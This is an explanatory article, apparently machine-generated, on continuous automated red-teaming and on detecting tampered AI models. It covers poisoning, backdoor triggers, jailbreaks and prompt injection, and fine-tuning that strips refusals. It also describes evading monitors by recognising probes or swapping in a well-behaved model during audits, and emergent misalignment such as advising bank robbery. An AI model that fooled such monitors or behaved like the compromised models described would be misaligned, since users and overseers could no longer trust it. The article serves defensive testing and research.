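# Continuous Automated Adversarial Testing and the Detection of Compromised AI Models

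## What a compromised model is and what a monitor can see

Continuous automated adversarial testing means attacking one's own AI model with software around the clock and checking the answers. Developers and their customers use it to find inputs that make a model misbehave. Another use is to look for signs that someone has tampered with the model, which requires different evidence because an untampered model can misbehave too.

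Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which write text one small piece at a time. Their behaviour depends mainly on their weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts. A compromise is an unauthorised change to a model's weights, its training data, the instructions and documents it receives, or the software that runs it.

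In an invented example, an online furniture shop runs a customer-service assistant. A developer trained the model and published its weights, and a hosting company runs the model on its servers. The shop is a customer of the host, and its software sends each conversation to the host over an API (a programming interface) and gets text back. Every conversation begins with a system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions, such as a rule against refunds after 30 days. The assistant also searches a collection of policy documents, keeps notes on earlier conversations as a memory, and can call software tools that look up orders and issue refunds.

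### Routes of compromise

The most direct way to compromise a model is to alter its weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists several people who could do this: an insider with control over model versions, someone in the supply chain who tampers with the files before the host downloads them, or an outsider who supplies an update or an adapter (a small add-on set of weights). Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, usually changes all the weights a little, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning in one domain also affects answers in others. Tampering of this kind may therefore leave traces in the model's answers to inputs that the tamperer never had in mind.

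An attacker can also alter the weights in a running server's memory. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes a demonstration by the security firm Eclypsium on an Nvidia platform. The altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and in another scenario the assistant told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attacker generally needs access to a network that reaches the server's management hardware, and certain protections must be off. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections can block them. Two independent experts found the work credible. GPUHammer, a cruder method, flips single bits in a graphics card's memory. According to iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack*, one flipped bit in the exponent of a 16-bit weight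 can cause a massive drop in performance. Such damage should be much easier to notice than an edit aimed at a few questions. Both methods change the weights in memory, so checking the model file on disk would not detect them.

An attacker can change the weights indirectly by getting poisoned text into the material that the developer trains on, or into the examples and ratings that teach the model how to respond. For instance, a contractor who supplies the shop's old support chats for fine-tuning could slip in a few hundred that praise one brand of mattress. The shop or the developer then runs the training itself, so the resulting file carries a genuine signature. The poisoning may affect the model's responses on a topic, such as mattresses, or it may create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

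Changing the system prompt takes much less skill. An insider at the shop or the host can do it, and so can a faulty update. Chauvin and colleagues count three times in 2025 when modified prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that secretly modifies its users' queries by adding a prompt designed to remove the model's restraints. Such changes leave the weights as they were. Every conversation receives the new text, but an instruction that concerns only warranties may have little visible effect on a question about delivery.

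A host may also serve a different model from the one it names, usually for money. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, studies providers that send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model and bill for the advertised one. In its setup, the provider chooses these requests at random, regardless of their subject, and no single response reveals the swap. The substitute can also be a version of the same model with lower-precision weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which audits the gateways that pass requests from customers to hosts, tests for a version with weights stored in 4 bits instead of the reference's 16. A swap is a compromise if it is unauthorised. If the host announced the cheaper version and the shop agreed, it is an ordinary change, however much it affects the answers.

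Finally, an attacker can leave the model unchanged and tamper with the documents and tools it uses. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems that use tools, lists possible attackers, including people who control web pages or documents the system reads, insiders with access to the document store, plug-in suppliers, and anyone who has taken over a connected service. A forged returns policy in the shop's document store or a tampered refund tool affects only the conversations that use it. In both cases the model's weights still match the developer's originals, so comparing them would not reveal the attack.

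### Attacks on an unaltered model

A shopper tells the assistant that she is the shop's manager and is testing the refund tool, and the assistant refunds a sofa she bought a year ago. Nobody has changed the assistant. It still applies the 30-day rule to the next shopper, and the same message might well have worked on the day it went live.

Security researchers call attacks of this sort jailbreaks or prompt injections. In Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's definitions, a jailbreak induces a model to violate its safety policies, while a prompt injection causes the model, or the application around it, to treat an attacker's text as instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives inside other material, such as an email that a shopper asks the assistant to summarise.

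Suppose that an employee of the host adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to approve any refund request that mentions a certain discount code. The transcript would look much the same as the false manager's, with an odd message followed by a refund that breaks the rules. But the discount code would have had no effect on the original assistant, whereas the false manager's message would have had the same chance of success. Evidence of compromise must therefore show that the system has changed, and a single alarming answer doesn't show that.

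The distinction between an attack on a healthy system and a compromised system is less clear when the attack has lasting effects. In Dehghantanha's classification, instructions injected into a prompt last for the session, whereas poisoned entries in a document index or memory persist. If the assistant saves the hidden instructions from the shopper's email in its memory and follows them in later conversations, the attack has compromised the system, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

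### Levels of access

How well anyone can establish such a difference depends on what they can inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses three terms from software testing to describe levels of access. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information. The most useful such information for monitoring is the probability the model gave each piece of text. With white-box access, a person can inspect the whole model, including its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for an input), and can fine-tune it. The paper puts access to training data, source code and internal documents in a separate category called outside-the-box access.

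The developer has white-box access and usually the training records. A host that runs published weights also has white-box access, but may know little about the training data. The shop has black-box access to the served model and sometimes grey-box access. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway, return probabilities on request, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

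Outside auditors often have the least access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators are often restricted to black-box access and get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for instance, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that in practice developers still decide what access to give. Both works are about assessing a model's safety rather than detecting tampering, but an auditor looking for tampering would face the same limits on access.

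These levels describe only access to the model, but the shop also has its own system prompt, documents and tool logs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for this position, a different meaning from Casper and colleagues'. In its running example, a financial firm's assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs and document store and replay conversations, but cannot examine the weights. The model's provider can test for a poisoned fine-tuning set. A regulator who sees only the outputs has to infer the cause from behaviour, with less confidence.

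The furniture shop can check its system prompt and policy documents without statistics, by comparing today's versions with approved copies. It needs to infer changes from outputs only for the parts it cannot inspect, chiefly the host's weights and serving software. Because the model's weights are published, the shop can run its own copy as a reference and compare the host's answers with that copy's, which is how *API-TAIL* works.

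### Sampling, temperature and log probabilities

Most deployed models can give different answers to the same question because of how they generate text, which makes their answers harder to compare.

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and a piece of software called the decoder picks one token. The decoder appends that token to the text and the cycle repeats. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability at temperature T is

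p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature is a setting that the host or the customer chooses. A low value concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens and a high value spreads it out.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a support assistant with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for an action. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. The same scores give these probabilities:

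| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, a healthy assistant denies about one request in fifty by chance. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software normally picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

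The log probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, conventionally computed at temperature 1. It is ln 0.637, or about −0.45, for looking up the order and about −3.95 for denying the request. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

Log probabilities can reveal tampering that is hard to detect from text alone. Suppose, in the same example, that tampering raises the score for denial from −1.0 to 0, which raises its probability from 1.9% to 5.1%. Greedy decoding still looks up the order, so a monitor that reads text at temperature zero sees no change. A monitor that reads text sampled at temperature 1 would need several hundred answers from before and after the tampering to be reasonably sure of the difference. The log probability moves from −3.95 to −2.98, and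 if the host returns it, the monitor can see the shift in a single response.

In practice, log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different processors. Chauvin and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and saw each token's log probability fluctuate around an average. These fluctuations can also change the output text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one fixed prompt through the model Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged from the solitary run at token 58, while the other three batches matched it. One such run does not show how often this happens, but it does show that a changed answer is not proof of a changed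 model.

### Comparing the present model with a baseline

Monitoring for compromise is therefore a statistical comparison. The monitor sends probes, or test inputs, to the present model and compares the results with a baseline, which is a set of answers or scores from the model in a trusted state. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, frame this as a hypothesis test. A scoring program gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity score. The default assumption is that the present model's score distribution lies within some distance ε of the baseline's, and the test checks whether there is enough evidence to reject it. If ε is zero, any change in the distribution counts. A team that keeps fine-tuning its own model can set ε higher to allow small shifts.

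Choosing the baseline is hard when someone else runs the model. *API-TAIL* points out that honest hosts use different temperatures, penalties on repeated words and default system prompts, mostly without documenting them. Normal behaviour therefore includes a range of configurations, and a monitor whose baseline covers only one of them will raise alarms about honest hosts. Widening the baseline to cover more of them can make the monitor miss a real substitution.

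The test can report a change when nothing has changed, or it can miss a real change. The false alarm rate is the probability of the first error when nothing has changed. For a fixed number of probes, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. False alarms also add up when the test is repeated. A team that runs a fresh test every hour with a false alarm rate of 5% should expect slightly more than one false alarm a day, and its staff will probably soon stop reading the alarms.

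A continuous monitor also has a detection delay, the time from the compromise to the alarm. Part of the delay is the wait for a probe that triggers the altered behaviour. If the tampering affects one probe in a hundred and the shop sends 20 an hour, the first affected answer appears after five hours on average, and one odd answer rarely justifies an alarm. The delay has no upper limit if an attacker can recognise the probes. In an earlier workshop paper of the same title, Richter, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe a vendor, or an attacker who has taken over a vendor's system, swapping in a well-behaved model for the length of an audit. They propose that the auditor pose as an ordinary consumer and keep testing.

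Their guarantee of eventual detection holds only if the auditor has access to a model that really is sound. Suppose the contractor poisoned the shop's fine-tuning chats in March and the shop recorded its baseline in April. Every later test would compare the compromised model with itself and correctly show no change. More probes or a more sensitive test would not help. The shop could instead use the weights that the developer published before the fine-tuning as its baseline. The comparison would then show the effects of the poisoning, mixed with every change that the shop intended, but anything planted during the developer's own training would still count as normal.

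## How automated adversarial testing runs continuously

The inputs a monitor sends to a model determine which changes it can detect. In continuous adversarial testing, software writes most of those inputs. Red teaming is the security term for attacking one's own system. The idea of having one language model red team another at scale goes back to a 2022 paper by Perez, Huang and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Current systems use the same basic design, in which one model writes test inputs, a second answers them and a separate program scores the answers. Newer systems also use each result to decide what to try next.

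### The loop, step by step

The furniture shop's team starts by listing the goals an attacker would have: a refund on an order more than 30 days old, another customer's address, or the text of the system prompt. Each goal needs a test of success. The team can check the refund tool's log for a refund, but people can disagree about whether an answer "helps with fraud".

An attacker model then writes a probe for one of the goals. *CART*, a 2026 paper from Microsoft Research by Zhang, Lv and colleagues, describes a system that gives the attacker model a description of the target, a category of risk, a strategy (such as false authority or splitting a goal into harmless-looking parts) and extracts from earlier attempts. The system may also supply a seed, an existing benchmark test case for the attacker to adapt. It requires the attacker to vary the persona, language, format or setting, because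 a search that has found one success otherwise tends to produce near copies of it.

The probe goes to the target, which for the shop should be the whole assistant, including its system prompt, documents and tools. A target that can act needs simulated tools that have no real effects. CART's simulated email, files, databases and command line record each call and return a fixed reply, so if the model tries to delete a file, the attempt is recorded but no file is deleted.

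A judge, often another language model with a written rubric, decides whether the attack worked. Model judges make mistakes, so an exact comparison is safer where the attack's goal allows one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a competition in which the organisers plant passwords and identifiers in the target's environment. An answer counts as a leak only if it contains a planted string, because a model acting as judge may accept a plausible but invented secret.

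The software then stores the probe and its origin, the answer, any tool calls and the verdict. A team that also wants to detect a compromise should store the model name the host reported, the temperature and the version of the system prompt. Without these, nobody can rerun the test under the same conditions.

To choose the next probe, CART first tries every risk category once and then favours the weak ones. If the system has run n_r tests in category r and found f_r failures, it draws a random number for each category,

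θ_r ~ Beta(f_r + 1, n_r − f_r + 1)

and picks the category with the largest draw. The beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 and narrows as tests accumulate, so a category with few tests still gets some large draws. Statisticians call this method Thompson sampling. Suppose the shop has run 20 refund tests with 5 failures and 2 leak tests with none. In a choice between the two, the leak category wins about 40% of the time, although it has produced nothing so far. After 20 leak tests without a failure, it would win about 1% of the time. In one of CART's runs, the first 12 rounds found no failure and the 13th found one. Of the 87 probes after the initial scan, 58 went to the two weakest categories.

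The last step turns each successful probe into a regression test, which checks whether an old fault has come back. The team keeps the probe's exact wording, the conversation before it, the state of the stand-in tools and the condition for success the same in every run. It should also send the probe more than once, because the model samples its answers. If a probe worked 6 times in 20 before a repair, a single failure afterward is weak evidence that the repair worked, since the probe already failed 70% of the time. Twenty straight failures would happen less than once in a thousand times if the repair had done nothing.

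### What the attack success rate measures

The usual summary of such a run is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = probes that the judge counts as successful / all probes that the judge scored

Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, computes it this way and multiplies by 100. The result depends heavily on what counts as a probe and what counts as a success.

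*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, presents an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) for adversarial testing. An operator describes goals in ordinary language, and the agent chooses attack methods, runs them and writes the report. In a test on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, the agent was given 68 goals. It ran 674 attacks made up of 7,727 individual trials in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

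The paper reports an attack success rate of 85% over three hours of testing, which matches 573 "findings" from 674 attacks. But its breakdown of outcomes lists 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. At least 152 of the findings must therefore come from attacks that the system classed as refusals, and 152 is also the number of findings it graded as low severity. Counting only full jailbreaks gives a success rate of 59.5%. If each full jailbreak involved only one successful trial, about 5% of all trials would have succeeded.

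The number of tries matters for a similar reason, and a success rate is hard to interpret without it. An attacker whose single probe works 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 independent tries 64% of the time. An attacker who adapts between tries can do better. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports success rates of around 37% at the first iteration, over 85% within three and close to 100% after ten in tests on customer-management software. Three independent tries at 37% would give 75%, so some of the rise probably comes from the attacker learning between tries.

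Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated scorers share the biases of the models they score, that no catalogue of attacks is complete, and that assessing every attack type and harm category would take days. They also have no comparison with expert testers. The same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, served as attacker and judge. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that the agent sometimes refuses to compose an attack because its underlying model treats the operator's goal as harmful. This could make a target look safer than it is, since a category the attacker model refused to test would show no successful attacks. A team should count such refusals separately.

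*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses 214,271 attempts on 30 of Dreadnode's hacking challenges. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. However, only 5.2% of the attacks used automation, and the participants chose their own methods. More skilled people may have been more likely to automate, so skill may account for part of the gap.

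### Adaptive search and static replay

CART tests more directly whether the feedback helps. Zhang and colleagues collected 4,090 seeds from public benchmarks, security frameworks and their own cases, and tested seven current models under two conditions. In the static condition, they sent stored prompts to the target unchanged. In the adaptive condition, Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the attacker and could rework the seeds based on earlier results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged both conditions.

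Adaptive testing found a higher failure rate than static replay for every target tested both ways. The gap was largest for targets with tools, where static replay found almost no failures. A stored prompt may target the right weakness but lack the context that triggers it, such as a document that appears to authorise the requested action.

These results are better evidence about the search than about safety in ordinary use. CART deliberately concentrates its tests where it has already found failures, so its failure rate is not an estimate of how often customers would encounter one. Its "failures" also include invented facts and excessive refusals, which are not successful attacks in the usual sense. The two conditions used different selections of seeds, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Adaptive search also did not always find more than replay. On one group of benchmarks, Kimi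 K2.6's average risk score for following instructions was 0.17 out of 5 under adaptive testing and 0.52 under replay. A team that replaced its fixed tests with adaptive ones could miss weaknesses it already knew about.

### Attack, retrain and repeat

Some teams feed successful attacks back into training. Astroware AI's HaloGuard 1.0 is a guard, a small model that screens each request before it reaches the main model. Its developers describe a seven-day cycle. For the first four days, outside contributors attack a guarded agent and earn rewards for the quality and novelty of their attacks. A filter removes near duplicates. Over the next three days, the developers select successful attacks and retrain the guard on them. Contributors then attack the new version in the next cycle. This testing is continuous but has no fixed attacker model, because people supply the attacks, possibly using their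 own software.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) extend the cycle to a second guard that checks the main model's answer as it is generated. They assign each successful attack to the guard that should have stopped it. If the request was recognisably harmful, they use it to train the first guard. If the request looked acceptable but the answer became harmful, they train the second guard on that example and a safe answer to the same request. This pairing is meant to teach the guard to judge the answer rather than the topic.

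It is still unclear whether all this makes the system steadily harder to attack. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves plotting robustness over successive versions to future work. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a comparable "break-fix" cycle at Microsoft, whose Phi-3 models remained vulnerable to new techniques after several rounds.

Weekly retraining also makes tampering harder to detect. The guard changes every week by design, so a baseline of its behaviour quickly goes out of date. Retraining also adds text from an open pool of strangers to the training data, which gives attackers a way to poison the model. The developers' selection of examples offers some protection, but someone who wanted the guard to overlook a particular phrase could try every week.

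### Why a rising success rate is ambiguous

Suppose the success rate of attacks on the shop's assistant was 5% in June and 15% in September. The assistant may have become easier to attack, through tampering or an ordinary update. But the attacker model may also have improved, perhaps because its developer released a new version, or the judge may have begun using a looser standard for success.

CART shows how large these other effects can be. Zhang and colleagues tested one target, Kimi K2.6, with every combination of their seven models as attacker and judge. The average failure rate was 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the attacker and 57.8% with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5 attacking, the rate ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% depending on the judge, whose verdicts also steered the search. The choice of attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation across the 49 combinations, the choice of judge for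 5.6%, and the particular pairing for the rest, though some of that remainder may be chance because each combination had only one run. A change of attacker model could quadruple the shop's measured attack success rate while the assistant stayed the same.

With a frozen probe set, the team sends the same probes each time and compares the results, so differences can't come from changes in the attacks. Promptfoo recommends this for detecting drift and warns that newly generated tests add variation "that can mask or simulate drift". In its typical schedule, existing tests are rerun daily and new ones are generated weekly or monthly.

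The judge also has to stay fixed. A team can keep a copy of an open-weight judge or use exact comparisons. If it must change judges, it can have the new one rescore a sample of old answers. Any difference in the verdicts comes from the judge, because the answers are the same.

Fixed probes cannot find new weaknesses, so the team also needs an adaptive set. Reading the two together separates most of the explanations, as long as the judge and settings stay the same:

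| Frozen set | Adaptive set | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Rising | The attacker model has improved, or the target has changed in an area that the frozen probes do not cover |
| Rising | Steady or rising | The target or something around it has changed |
| Falling | Steady or rising | Someone has repaired or trained against the frozen probes in particular |
| Steady | Steady | Neither set shows a change |

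The first row still has two possible explanations, and the shop can tell them apart using its reference copy of the published weights. It sends the September probes to both the host and that copy, with the same system prompt and settings. If the probes work equally well on both, a better attacker explains the rise. If they work much better on the host's version, something differs between the two systems.

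Even a frozen set of probes gives noisy results. If each of 200 probes has a 4% chance of success, the team should expect an average of 8 successes a day, but it will see 12 or more by chance about one day in ten. A statistical test has to account for this variation and for being repeated daily. A fixed limit can also miss a large increase. Promptfoo's example script raises an alarm when the attack success rate exceeds 15%, so a rise from 2% to 14% would not trigger it.

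A frozen set of probes loses much of its value once the developer trains the model on it. The model may learn to refuse those probes while similar ones still work, and the falling success rate then looks like a general improvement. Training on the set can also hide later tampering, because if someone weakens the model's refusals, the ones it was trained on most heavily may be among the last to change.

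Removing exact duplicates from the training data is not enough, because a reworded or translated probe can teach the same answer. To prevent this, *HaloGuard 1.0* groups every descendant of a concept, including its harmless counterpart, disguised versions and translations, and assigns the whole group to either training or testing. A team that turns successful attacks into training data could likewise keep some whole groups out of training. It should also keep those probes secret, since a tamperer who knows them can preserve the old answers to them.

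### Vassilev's argument for never stopping

There is also a theoretical argument for continuous testing. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The article builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. A preprint with the same title, Vassilev (2025), contains the proofs.

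The argument assumes that every decision an AI system makes is a computation, and that a fixed policy divides prompts into those it accepts and those it blocks. A checker enforces the policy and confirms a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. The attacker acts only through prompts. In the main theorem, prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited. The policy must then block infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a longer bad prompt by putting harmless text in front of a shorter one.

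For a number n and a blocked prompt x, the proof uses the statement that every program that outputs x is longer than n. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. A program can go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs and output the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large n it is shorter than n. If the checker confirmed every true statement of this kind, the program would output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker must fail to confirm some true statements.

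From this, Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. That step seems weak, because the statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a message without proving anything about it. The proof also never uses the need to answer legitimate requests. A theorem about real guardrails would have to include that need, because a filter that blocked every message would stop all attacks but be useless.

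A second theorem covers models with a limit on prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a big enough table could in principle sort them all. Vassilev argues that, in practice, nobody has the resources to go through them, which is surely true but doesn't depend on Gödel.

The conclusion may well be right anyway. Vassilev also points out that language is ambiguous, so the same sentence can be a historical question or a request for attack instructions. CART's adaptive search found failures in every model it tested. This evidence supports the practical advice better than the theorem does.

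In a June 2026 release, NIST advised red teams to search constantly for new adversarial prompts, developers to keep updating guardrails against them, and organisations to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

None of this shows that the search would reveal tampering. If every model gives way to some prompt, the team learns almost nothing about whether anyone has altered the model by finding one. An attacker like the one in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* already succeeds nearly every time within ten iterations on an unaltered agent, so it could hardly succeed more often on a compromised one. The search does provide probes with known results on a known date. The team can add these to the frozen set, where a change would show.

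### When to test and what it costs

The shop can run an adversarial test before a new system prompt or tool goes live, and Promptfoo's example script blocks the release if too many attacks succeed. This catches mistakes in the shop's own changes. A host can swap the model without going through the shop's release process, so the shop also needs to run tests on a schedule.

Promptfoo's example runs every day at 2 a.m. Any hour works for testing ordinary updates, but a fixed hour makes it easy for an attacker to swap in a well-behaved model during the test. Running tests at random times makes this harder.

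After an alarm, the team should do a third kind of run, repeating the probes whose results changed many times on both the host's version and the team's own reference copy. It should save the results before anyone reinstalls or repairs anything, because doing so may destroy evidence.

Calls to models account for most of the computing. Each round of CART calls the attacker, the target and the judge, so a run takes about three calls per round before retries. One of the paper's 1,000-round runs takes about 3,000 calls, and a 3,200-round run on agents takes about 9,600, plus tool steps. Replaying a frozen set skips the attacker model, so the shop's 200 probes would take 400 calls a day, or 200 if an exact comparison replaces the judge. Frozen tests therefore need few enough calls to run often, while adaptive searches are better suited to weekly or monthly runs.

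Adaptive searches also take time because each round depends on the one before. A team can run several searches in parallel, but it can't speed up a single search by splitting it. Stopping a search early is risky because the failure rate may not have settled. When Zhang and colleagues tracked this rate in batches of 15 cases, it moved a lot early on, but each curve stayed within 1.5 percentage points between 225 and 285 cases.

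Staff time may be the larger expense. Dreadnode's three-hour run produced 232 findings that it graded critical. Help Net Security notes that someone still has to decide which of them are real, which to fix and which to accept as known risks.

Published guidance supports the general approach. OWASP, a software-security organisation, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026. The manual sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It emphasises reproducible findings, measurable outcomes and integration with defensive operations, all of which fit the practice of turning successful attacks into regression tests. Vassilev's preprint lists drift detection, anomaly detection and audit trails among the guardrails of a deployed system, and connects them with the "Measure"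 and "Manage" functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

NIST's June release calls for constant work but doesn't say how often to test. The shop has to set its own interval based on how much harm an undetected change could do. It might test the refund tool every hour, because a compromised assistant could give away money all night, and test questions about delivery times once a day.

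## What harmful outputs, leaks and falling performance indicate

A scheduled test of the furniture shop's assistant can reveal harmful answers, leaks of confidential material, or worse performance on ordinary tasks. Tampering can cause any of these, but so can updates, mistakes and chance, and some tampering causes none of them.

### Harmful answers and lost refusals

To measure harmful outputs, a team needs a fixed set of harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compiled 330 such requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

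The benchmark showed how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. Training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate across 330 answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Another ten examples, none of them toxic, taught the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and comply cheerfully with harmless requests. They raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%. A daily test of just 20 harmful requests would be enough to detect either change.

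Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised the attack success rate on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4% with only 100 Alpaca examples. The rate still exceeded 50% when they used the 100 examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with refusing. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss in models that take spoken input, where fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised the jailbreak success rate from single digits to as much as 87%.

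Looking for the cause inside the Llama model, Guo and colleagues found that its later layers still produced a signal towards refusal after the harmless training, but a stronger signal towards compliance outweighed it. Replacing the trained model's final-layer activations with those from before the training restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Refusal seems to depend on a late step in the computation that ordinary training easily disturbs.

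That step is also easy to reverse, since ten examples of refusals brought the attack success rate back to 0%. Someone who fine-tunes a model for another purpose could therefore add a few refusals to the training data and probably keep the harmful-output score about the same. A backdoor can also hide the change. Qi and colleagues built one that left the harmfulness rate at 4.2% on plain requests but raised it to 63.3% when three trigger words followed the request.

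A jump in harmful answers is good evidence that something has changed, but weak evidence of who changed it or why. The host may have fine-tuned the model on harmless data and not retested it. The system prompt also affects the score. The unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.8%, 4.5% and 5.5% with three different system prompts. The team should also look at each category of request separately, because an average over all 11 would dilute a change in one. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, refusals weakened most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning.

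### Emergent misalignment

A tamperer may want a model to write insecure software and have no interest in its refusals. A monitor without coding probes may still detect this tampering, because training a model on insecure code can also change its other behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among these answers.

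How often the effect appeared depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational, so training on code was not enough to cause it.

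Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 general prompts, using a stricter judge than the original study. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. One model, trained on bad car-maintenance advice, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is encouraging for monitoring because a careful tamperer would presumably use subtle ones.

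The effect is less reliable in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds, and compared how they completed 240 unfinished sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly worse after training on insecure code with both seeds, while three others were worse with one seed.

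The standard questions may be part of the problem. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters on 13 training sets. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the usual eight questions. The authors' own benchmark has 3,202 items and scores eight behaviours separately, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. For each behaviour it computes a shift,

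Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of the bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. On this measure the insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18, which would take a rate of 10% to about 26%. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

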